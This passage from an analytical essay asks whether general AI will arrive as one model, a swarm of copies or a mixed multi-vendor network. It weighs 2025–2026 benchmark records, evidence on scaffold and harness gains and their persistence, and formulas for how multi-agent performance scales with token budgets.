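Before the end of the month, according to The Decoder, Poetiq had put its loop around GPT-5.2 and reported 75 per cent for under $8 a task. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 52.9 because this time the tasks were public. Scaffolds led again in 2026. IntuitionLabs lists 83.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6 for a newer Deep Think, then 95.1 and 97.9 for scaffolds from Imbue and Confluence Lab, which were also tested on public tasks. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz,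 2026) quotes ARC Prize as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent by November 2026. Outside scaffolds therefore stayed slightly ahead of the newest model, at least on public tasks, but each time they needed a laboratory's newest model to do so.

ARC Prize also holds a contest for small systems that run offline under strict limits on computation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent, up from a winning score of 24.03 per cent a year earlier. Chen's remarkable result shows how little computation a purpose-built system needs to solve these puzzles. But the strongest commercial models cannot enter, because the contest requires open, offline systems, so the result doesn't show whether such a system would beat the best general model.

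### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline. Early results were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

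OpenAI's researchers suspected that the official scaffold was partly responsible. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. In July the company tried two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

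ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's own memory features, which for OpenAI are the same two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a total cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. Extra spending can't explain this gap, because the higher-scoring run cost less.

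In November the updated GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent with the adapter, and it scored 70.3 per cent in the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard harness according to Mowshowitz's review of that model, and 81.2 per cent in ARC Prize's results of 4 December according to Faisal. The 81.2 per cent is still the highest score in the standard harness.

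| Model, semi-private games | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes these results to the harness, but the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, no search program and no second model. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, as OpenAI's products do and as the model was trained to work. GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support the explanation that access to this reasoning raised the scores. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, while every setting scored at least 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

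ARC Prize reasonably replies that a future general AI should also manage in the standard harness by deciding what to write down, just as a person who loses their train of thought after every move can still keep a good notebook. The disagreement is about which harness counts as the "simplest scaffold that lets the model attempt the task". Depending on the answer, the gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is 30 points or close to zero.

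Who built the adapter matters more for judging between the paths than which side is right. A laboratory will write good memory software for its next model whether it expects that model to be general by itself, plans to run a thousand copies of it, or sells components to other firms' networks. A gap produced by the maker's own adapter therefore fits every path, and a forecaster should barely update on it.

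The model also mattered more than the harness. Between July and November, OpenAI's best score in the *standard* harness rose 62.5 points, from 7.8 to 70.3 per cent. Faisal suggests that the surrounding software can change a score as much as the model does, and the adapter made a large but smaller difference, adding 30 to 48 points to the three models that ARC Prize tested with and without it.

Outside scaffolds have produced near-perfect scores as well. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, report 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16 per cent in the official harness. They ran the test themselves, and ARC Prize does not release its semi-private games, so the two figures probably come from different games. Schema's 99 per cent with two of Anthropic's models has the same weakness. These results make it likely that a good scaffold could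 get much more from mid-2026 models than the official scores suggested, but they don't establish a record.

ARC Prize's main ranking for ARC-AGI-3 leaves out systems prepared specially for the test. Otherwise, a designer could write so much advice into a scaffold that the score would measure the designer's intelligence. The rule is sensible for ARC Prize's purpose, but it means that a single model would top this ranking whether general AI was arriving as one model or as a network of agents.

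ARC Prize examined GPT-6 Astra in one elaborate outside scaffold, PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code. The model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game. An engineer might once have sold those four programs as a scaffold. If models routinely write such software for themselves during a task, an outside firm has less to add, which favours the monolithic path and the swarm over a mixed network.

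### Coding and office work

Scaffolds might matter more in jobs with large files and many tools than in puzzle games, which are an unusual kind of work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to vary the model, the scaffold and the benchmark separately. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have hidden a large difference in cost on one web-browsing test, where Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called Browser-Use scored 40 per cent for about $1,600 and GPT-5 in a different scaffold scored 42 per cent for about $170.

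The leaderboard also produced one of the clearest gaps between scaffolds running the same model. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code. In December 2025 Kapoor reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in the leaderboard's own scaffold and 78 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The better scaffold again came from the model's maker. After Kapoor corrected grading errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95 per cent. That 17-point rise was nearly half as large as the 36-point gain from changing the scaffold.

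On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, the gap was much smaller. The benchmark's creators publish mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code that gives the model only a command line. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4 per cent with this scaffold in late 2025. It scored 79.2 per cent with Live-SWE-agent, a scaffold that rewrites its own tools as it works, and 80.9 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. The more elaborate scaffolds added five or six points to a model that solved about three quarters of the tasks with almost no help. The tasks are public, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026 because it had found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training.

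Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, gives better evidence for outside scaffolds. On its leaderboard in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 58 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code, about 63 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral scaffold, and about 70 in Droid, from the start-up Factory. Factory, which had trained no frontier model, got 12 points more from Anthropic's model than Anthropic's own product did, though the leaderboard did not control for cost.

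METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found no such advantage when it checked its own methods in February 2026. METR estimates models' time horizons, and critics had suggested that its plain scaffolds made models look weaker than they were. It therefore ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared both with its usual scaffolds. When METR resampled the tasks many times, Claude Code outperformed the usual scaffold in about half of the samples, and Codex did so in about one in seven.

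METR's result is hard to reconcile with the 36-point gap on CORE-Bench unless the gap depends mainly on how badly the plain scaffold fits the model. METR has years of practice at running agents on its own tasks, and its scaffolds already let a model use tools and see its earlier work. In the CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 comparisons, the weaker scaffold seems to have obstructed the model. Removing an obstruction can add many points, but only once. This doesn't settle whether other scaffold gains last when a new model arrives.

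### One model or several

Almost all of these scaffolds run on one model at a time. Poetiq's verified entry used Gemini 3 Pro, Droid used Opus 4.6, and each ARC-AGI-3 adapter works with one company's models. Their results are evidence about the value of good software, but not about whether models with different skills can do more together than the best of them can alone. A firm that finds the best scaffold for a single model can even make it more likely that general AI arrives as one model, because the model's developer can copy the idea or train the next model to do without it.

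Schema's best score involved two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The scaffold used Fable 5, the stronger model, only to replay games in which Opus 4.8 had done badly, and neither model supplied a skill that the other needed.

A better example of a mixture is ByteDance's Trae Agent, which took first place on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 with 75.2 per cent. It had models from Anthropic and Google write several candidate repairs each, discarded the weak ones and used another agent to choose among the rest. But about three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported 72.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 with one attempt, and 80.2 per cent when the same model made many attempts in parallel and the best was selected. The two companies used different scaffolds and budgets, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, copies of one model did at least as well as the mixture, which suggests that Trae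 Agent gained more from repeated attempts and selection than from combining different companies' models.

The ARC-AGI-3 results point to a further difficulty for networks that mix models from different makers. Much of the adapter's benefit came from reasoning that the provider keeps hidden and feeds back only to its own model. If a network handed a half-finished game from OpenAI's model to Google's, Google's model would receive the visible notes without the reasoning behind them, roughly as in the standard harness. Better notes could reduce the loss, and scores in the standard harness are rising quickly, but for now the memory features of commercial models favour using one maker's models.

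### What each path predicts

If general AI is arriving as a single model, raw models should hold most records, and an outside scaffold should lead only until the next big model release. Results should look nearly the same if it is arriving as a same-model swarm, because these tests mostly examine one agent at a time. If it is arriving as a mixed network, systems that combine several developers' models should already be winning some verified records at a reasonable price and keeping them through at least one new generation of models.

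The records of 2025 and 2026 look more like the first two cases. Poetiq's verified lead ended after three weeks, the largest gaps that ARC Prize verified came from the makers' own software, and none of the verified ARC-AGI records described here belongs to a system that combines several developers' models. A reasonable estimate of this pattern's probability is about 0.75 on both the monolithic and swarm paths, and 0.5 on the mixed path. The pattern therefore favours a single model over a mixed network by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but favours neither a single model nor a swarm over the other. A forecaster who began with the invented 50, 30 and 20 per cent for the monolithic, swarm and mixed paths would move to about 54, 32 and 14.

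The ratio is not larger because the tests give mixed networks little chance to win. ARC Prize's rules keep specially built systems out of its main ranking for ARC-AGI-3, and a puzzle or a software fault is small enough for one agent to handle. A network's advantage might first appear in work that spans law, engineering and purchasing, which no leaderboard of comparable quality covers. Mixed networks could also be a year or two from their best form. Reversing the update would take much stronger evidence, such as a system built on several developers' models that holds a record on hidden tasks for six months at equal cost. That result would justify a ratio of about 5 in favour of the mixed network.

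## Do the gains from scaffolds survive the next model?

A scaffold may still be useful after it loses its record to a new model. When an OpenAI model caught up with Poetiq's scaffold, the company put the scaffold around that model, and it apparently still helped. If each new model can do alone what its predecessor needed a scaffold to do, capability is concentrating in single models. If scaffolds add as much to each new model as they did to the last, some capability remains outside the models, where a group of agents could supply it.

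### Why developers abandon frameworks

Developers constantly abandon the frameworks they use to build agents, often for reasons that have no bearing on how general AI will arrive.

Sometimes the model learns to do the scaffold's job. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes testing o1-preview on software faults inside Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates a fault, repairs it and checks the repair. OpenAI used the pipeline because it had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files. But it trained the full o1 model to write and run code, which removed that reason for the pipeline.

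In other cases, a better framework replaces the scaffold. OpenHands, an open-source project for coding agents, built its early product around a scaffold called CodeActAgent. According to *OpenHands: The Platform-Shaped Agent*, that scaffold is now "legacy" and the project has moved its core to a new Software Agent SDK. Software, not the model, still runs the agent loop and supplies the tools.

Vendors also merge and retire their products. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced the Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen, its framework for conversations among agents, with Semantic Kernel, its framework for connecting models to business software. Developers can still run several agents together in the new framework. The same year, OpenAI told developers that in August 2026 it would shut down its Assistants API, which stored conversations and ran tools. It directed them to its newer Responses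 API, which does much the same work.

The end of a framework is evidence for general AI arriving as one model only if a model took over the framework's job. Where the users went is a rough guide. If they moved to a model with almost no scaffolding, the model probably does the job now, and if they moved to another framework, the job still needs software. But a vendor may retire a product because better models had already left it with few customers, and its announcement may not mention this.

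### Measuring how much of a gain remains

A more direct test is to put the new model in the old scaffold. Let *m*₁ be the old model, *m*₂ the new one, *s* the old scaffold and *s*₀, as before, the simplest one. The retained gain is

R = [S(*m*₂, *s*) − S(*m*₂, *s*₀)] / [S(*m*₁, *s*) − S(*m*₁, *s*₀)]

with all four scores S measured at the same cost per task. R is 1 if the scaffold helps the new model as much as it helped the old one, and 0 if it no longer helps. It is negative if the scaffold now gets in the way.

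Suppose a scaffold raised the old model's score from 40 to 60 per cent and raises the new model's from 70 to 74. The gain has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so R is 0.2. This slightly understates the scaffold's remaining effect, because a model that already scores 70 has less room to improve. Log-odds, defined as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a score *p*, correct for this ceiling. On this scale the gain fell from 0.81 to 0.20, so about a quarter remains. If the scaffold had kept its whole effect on this scale, it would have raised the new model's score from 70 to 84 per cent.

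Chance can easily distort a result like this. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the difference between 70 and 74 per cent has a standard error of almost 3 points if the two runs are independent. The true gain could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost 10 points, and R could be anything up to nearly one half. Liu and Han (2026) measured this noise in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models through three coding harnesses and then repeating runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one.

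The test requires trying the same harness components on models of different ability. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that few studies do this. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories' less exact accounts of which components they removed.

### OpenAI's olympiad strategy

The best-documented case is OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model further on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. OpenAI's engineers also wrote a procedure for choosing which solutions to submit, because a model can generate thousands per problem and the contest allows only 50 submissions.

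The procedure split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and validators that checked whether those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The procedure kept the inputs that passed at least three quarters of the validators, ran the 10,000 programs on them, and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on every input.

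It scored each group with a learned function and subtracted points for errors on the generated inputs, failures on the contest's public tests, and each earlier submission from the same group. It took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, submitted the best program from the best group, and stopped work on a subtask once it had full marks. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating the submission process on earlier olympiads.

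At the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the submission limit to 10,000 and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had already written many of the right answers but could not reliably pick them out.

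OpenAI later ran o3, its next reasoning model, on the same six problems with the 50-submission limit. It sampled 1,024 solutions per problem, didn't divide the problems into subtasks, and submitted the 50 solutions that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64 with this far simpler rule.

OpenAI also simulated contests on CodeForces, a competitive programming site whose ratings resemble those in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so the ratings are already on a log-odds scale and need no correction for a ceiling.

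| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 without the strategy | 2724 | 395.64 |

The strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, but o3 without the strategy scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi with it. More than two thirds of the strategy's gain came from its simplest part, a filter that rejected programs that failed the public tests.

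OpenAI's explanation is that o3 learned a version of the strategy in training. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, simpler but slower program and compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. This check, which nobody had specified, did part of what the engineers' procedure did with its generated tests.

The comparison shows that o3 outscored an older model that used an elaborate scaffold. It doesn't show how much of the scaffold's gain would remain with o3, because OpenAI did not report running o3 in that scaffold. The scaffold might have added another 50 points to o3's score or none at all. OpenAI also trained o3 much more heavily, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning to check answers and how much came from being better at programming.

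The procedure was soon back in use. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (October 2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues described GenCluster, an NVIDIA system that also generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits programs from them in turn. With GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. So the strategy that o3 had apparently made unnecessary was still useful for another model on a newer set of problems.

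### What Anthropic removed from its harnesses

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of removing parts of a harness as models improve. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a system that builds whole applications from a request of a few sentences. An earlier version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as its context window filled, so the harness periodically cleared the window and started a new agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets. The harness also made the model build one feature at a time. He dropped that rule with Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for more than two hours without it.

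Rajasekaran kept two other parts, a planning agent and an evaluator agent. Without the planner, the model started building too soon and produced applications with fewer features. The evaluator clicked through the finished application as a user would, and found that the record button in a music program captured no sound. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was a waste of money on features the model could build reliably, but it still helped with the hardest ones.

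These are an engineer's judgements of a few applications, and no benchmark supports them. They are still credible, partly because Rajasekaran reports a failure. A first attempt to drastically simplify the harness made the results worse, and only removing one part at a time showed which parts mattered.

A larger cut followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions) for the company's more advanced models. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Claude Code 시스템 프롬프트 80% 삭제* (2026), a Korean summary, adds that the company's coding tests showed no measurable loss. If those instructions had once raised scores, their retained gain was about zero. According to the summary, strict instructions written to keep older models safe had also begun to interfere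 with the newer models' judgement.

But the same company found a harness feature that became more useful with later models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a web search test, for models that use compaction to summarise their history. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent whatever its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent. Some of that rise must come from the models being better at search, but Opus 4.5 also scored higher with a larger budget.

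The parts that Anthropic removed had mostly made decisions for the model, such as when to start over or which feature to build next. Compaction gives the model more room to work and lets it decide what to keep. Gains from extra resources may therefore outlast gains from hand-written procedures. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) fits this idea. It restricted a model's context window to 20,480 tokens (word fragments) and compared two settings of one harness. The setting that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of software faults fully solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. It also helped three other models without retuning. All of the models were short of context space, which a developer could also fix by using a larger window.

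Where space is less tight, the choice of harness now seems to affect cost more than accuracy. Liu and Han compared two full-scale coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. No harness led consistently, and where the data could put an upper bound on the difference between two harnesses, that bound was 2 to 5 points. OpenCode was an exception on two models, trailing by 8 to 9 points on one and leading by 14 on the other. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran 80 private tasks in the model maker's own harness and in a neutral one. The maker's harness scored 1.25 points lower with Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5, while the neutral harness cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of at most 8 points in accuracy but up to fortyfold in tokens used.

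None of these studies tracks one scaffold from an old model to its successor. A business could have good reason to pay for a harness that cuts its bills by a third, so strong sales of such harnesses would not show that they extend what the model can do.

### Folding a team back into one agent

Many scaffolds divide work among several agents, and the case against designing that division by hand predates the current models. In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written for OpenHands when GPT-4o was a leading model, Graham Neubig used the example of CodeR, a team of five agents that repaired software. One agent managed, and the others reproduced the fault, located it, edited the code and verified the result. All five ran on the same model. Neubig pointed out that the verifier couldn't search the code, because the designers had given the search tools to another agent. Details also disappeared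 whenever one agent summarised its work for the next.

Neubig's essay proposed one agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and a single prompt containing all its instructions. It allowed two exceptions, for agents that have access to private information and agents that act on behalf of different people. Better models would not remove these exceptions, because they depend on who owns the information and whom the agent serves. The exceptions are a reason to expect networks of agents to persist, but not to expect them to become general first.

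In October 2026 Anthropic gave its customers similar advice, based on real deployments. Diane Sarkis, in Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), describes companies that copied their organisation chart by giving each department its own subagent. Each subagent had its own context window, tools and instructions, and worked under a coordinator. In comparisons across several large customers, one agent that loaded instructions and tools only when it needed them often did better than a team of subagents, and often at lower cost. Sarkis found that much of the older structure did work that the model could now do itself. The Japanese edition, *エージェントの構築* (2026), dates the models' improvement from Opus 4.5 and mentions a customer whose single agent ran about twice as fast as its team of subagents.

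Sarkis still recommends subagents when a crowded context measurably harms performance, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) describes the recommended procedure, which is close to a retained-gain test in reverse. A company collects about ten sample tasks with known good answers, merges in one subagent at a time, and runs every task several times after each change. In one case, the merged support agent became faster but answered a question about a delivery date without looking the date up, a necessary step that the shipping specialist had taken.

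KIberblick notes that the article also advertises Anthropic's migration tools and names no customers. Anthropic gains if customers believe that one Claude model is enough, but it charges for usage, so advising them to use less goes against its interest. The advice is moderate evidence that hand-built teams are losing their value, but weak evidence against mixed networks, because these customers build on Anthropic's own platform and the teams they merged were probably all Claude agents.

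Merging a subagent into the main agent also leaves some of the scaffold in place. The subagent's prompt becomes a "skill", a file of instructions that the main agent opens when a task needs it, and the subagent's connections to other software become tools. The company's specialist knowledge therefore stays outside the model.

### Models that organise other agents

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected people to go on designing teams of agents. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) retracts that forecast and attributes the mistake to the Bitter Lesson. His main example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, announced in September 2026. Thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups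 and changed their direction once, while the company's Codex agent passed the best ideas between groups. The agents within each group organised the exchange of ideas themselves.

Mollick also tried this on a small scale, asking Codex to brainstorm essay ideas and choose one. The model started three agents. When Mollick outlined three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents.

The research group Epoch AI had anticipated this change in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. It observed that developers often coordinated agents by writing fixed roles into the software, and expected them to train agents to coordinate instead.

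If models have learned to organise agents, Mollick's examples count against orchestration software as a lasting source of capability. They fit a same-model swarm at least as well as a single model. A model that takes over the orchestrator's job can make a hand-written organisation chart obsolete without reducing the gain from having many agents, and OpenAI still used thousands of them for the proof. The examples offer less support for a mixed network, because a laboratory can most easily train coordination among copies of its own model.

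### New scaffolds at the new limit

Rajasekaran draws a different conclusion from the parts that Anthropic removed, arguing that as models improve, the range of useful harnesses "doesn't shrink" but moves to harder tasks that no model can yet do alone.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026), published on the OpenHands blog in April 2026, describes a team system called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which others and gives each engineer agent a separate copy of the code. The manager merges their work as they finish, and tests check each change. CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 points at writing software libraries from scratch and by 26.7 points at reproducing research papers. Geng reports consistent gains across three models from different makers. Neubig, who had argued for single agents, co-wrote the underlying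 paper. The two positions are compatible because CodeR split the repair of one fault among five agents, while CAID divides projects with dozens of parts.

Programming contests show the same shift. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) combined specialised training with GenCorrect, a new procedure that refines solutions over repeated rounds, and applied it to the 2025 and 2026 olympiads.

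These examples show that people keep building scaffolds, but not that each new scaffold adds as much as the last. To find out, researchers would have to measure, over several model releases, how much old scaffolds still improve new models and how much each new model gains from the best scaffold available for it.

| What happens over several releases | Retained gain of old scaffolds | Gain from the best new scaffold |
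|---|---|---|
| Models absorb the work of scaffolds | Falls | Falls |
| Useful scaffolds move to harder tasks | Falls | Stays level |
| Some structure keeps its value | Stays high | Stays level or grows |

Anthropic's removals fit both of the top two rows, so they cannot refute Rajasekaran on their own. The gains in the right-hand column have to be measured in log-odds and on tasks that are difficult for current models, because on an old benchmark they will fall towards zero as every model approaches a perfect score. A cheap first step would be to rerun CAID with Claude Opus 5.5 at the same cost as a single agent.

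A register of frameworks would help with the rest. It would record each framework's release date, the models it first ran on, its gain over a raw model at launch and after each new model release, when and why maintenance stopped, and what users adopted next. Package downloads and code repositories can supply most of the dates, but someone would have to judge why maintenance stopped, ideally without knowing which path the answer would favour.

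Suppose the register listed 40 frameworks from 2024 and 30 of them were gone by the end of 2026. If better frameworks had replaced 15 and vendors had merged or retired 9, models would have absorbed only 6. Three quarters of the frameworks would have disappeared within three years, but that figure alone would not favour any path. The register should include obscure frameworks from the start, because a list compiled afterwards would contain mainly the successful ones. It should count frameworks still in use as having lasted at least until the present.

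### How far to update

If a single model will become general first, scaffolds should keep less of their gain with each release, and the best new scaffolds should add less and less. If a swarm of copies of one model will be first, hand-written roles should disappear, but the tools that let many copies work together, such as separate workspaces and message boards, should stay useful, and models should learn to use them. If a mixed network will be first, scaffolds that combine different makers' models should keep much of their gain through several releases, because each new model improves one member and leaves the others' special skills useful.

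So far, hand-written procedures have lost their value quickly, resources such as memory have kept theirs better, and new team scaffolds still help on long projects. A reasonable estimate of the probability of this pattern is 0.7 on the monolithic path, 0.8 on the swarm path and 0.55 on the mixed path. These estimates give likelihood ratios of about 1.3 for the monolithic path over the mixed path and slightly over 1.1 for the swarm path over the monolithic path. The invented forecaster, who gave the three paths 54, 32 and 14 per cent after the benchmark records, would now give them about 53, 36 and 11 per cent.

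The ratios are this close to 1 because the evidence overlaps with those records, where new models had already caught up with old scaffolds, and because much of it comes from two laboratories that sell models. It would be far more informative if a scaffold combining several developers' models kept at least half of its gain through two new generations, at equal cost. That result might justify a ratio of 4 in favour of the mixed network.

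## Do many agents achieve more than one agent on the same budget?

Team scaffolds still help on long projects, but a team of agents usually uses a larger budget than a single agent. Forty copies of a model can read, try and check more in an hour than one copy can, so they will probably achieve more. Whether a swarm of copies of the same model belongs with the monolithic path depends on whether one copy could do as well with the swarm's whole budget.

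### Equal tokens, unequal time

Tokens are the natural unit for the budget, because a model's computation and its price both rise with the number of tokens it reads and writes. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent on Claude Opus 4 planned a search and gave parts of it to agents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI points out that these agents work on different subtasks and change nothing in a shared environment, so they don't undo one another's work. The system beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. But Anthropic also reported that such teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

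Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, cite Anthropic's view that much of the advantage of teams of agents comes from extra computation. They tested this by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of "thinking tokens", the tokens spent on intermediate reasoning. The questions required linking several facts, and the models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0 per cent for teams whose members debated and 37.6 per cent for teams that worked through the question in sequence. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

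Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that team members pass on. Since the agents write *M* from *C*,

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose a clue, but it can't add one.

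The theorem assumes that an agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela accept that real models do not, so a short, clean message can be more useful than a long, muddled history. The theorem also has little bearing on web search and mathematics, two kinds of work that swarms do well. Agents that search the web bring in documents that were in no agent's context. In mathematics, the axioms already determine whether a result is true, so the difficulty is finding a proof.

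An evaluator also has to count the tokens a system actually used. When Tran and Kiela set a thinking budget for Gemini, a single call produced much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed. A team making several calls under the same budget produced more than the single call, so the two probably did different amounts of reasoning despite their equal settings.

Using many agents can also save time. The housing association's forty agents could finish in about a fortieth of the time one agent would need, even if the total cost were the same or slightly higher. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures this separately from accuracy. Its parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, and its parallelism gain is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate, but Claude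 Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer agents at once and had at least as high a gain. Extra agents save no time if they wait for one another or repeat the same work.

### What a hundred copies are worth

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple formula for the trade between tokens and time in "Swarm Scaling" (2026), which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes at length. Ord treats a swarm as another way of spending more computation when a model runs. Suppose each of *N* agents uses *t* tokens. The swarm then performs as well as one agent that uses

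*N*^λ × *t*

tokens. If λ is 1, the copies lose nothing by working side by side. If λ is 0, the extra copies are worthless. Economists use a similar quantity for human researchers and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another's work.

Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. So 10^λ lies between 3 and 5, and λ lies between about 0.48 and 0.70. Ord also describes a swarm of four agents that needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent. If the single agent used *T* tokens, each of the four used about *T*/2, so 4^λ × *T*/2 = *T* and λ is about 0.5. Because the four agents ran in parallel, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

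The same arithmetic works for 100 agents.

| 100 agents | λ = 0.48 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth, if each uses *t* tokens | 9*t* | 10*t* | 25*t* |
| Time needed to match one agent | 1/9 | 1/10 | 1/25 |
| Total tokens needed to match one agent | 11 times | 10 times | 4 times |

If *N* agents share a fixed budget of *B* tokens, each gets *B*/*N*, and together they do as well as one agent with *N*^λ × *B*/*N* tokens, or *B*/*N*^(1−λ). For any λ below 1, this is less than *B*. With λ at 0.5, a hundred agents do only as well as one agent with a tenth of the budget. By Ord's account, many agents achieve less than one agent on the same budget, and the reason to use them is to finish sooner.

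The formula can fail in two ways. First, λ may change with the size of the swarm. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests of teams that built web applications. The tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. If λ were constant and positive, the tokens each agent needs for a given job would keep falling as agents were added. If the larger teams built nothing better, each agent beyond the eighth added to the others' work.

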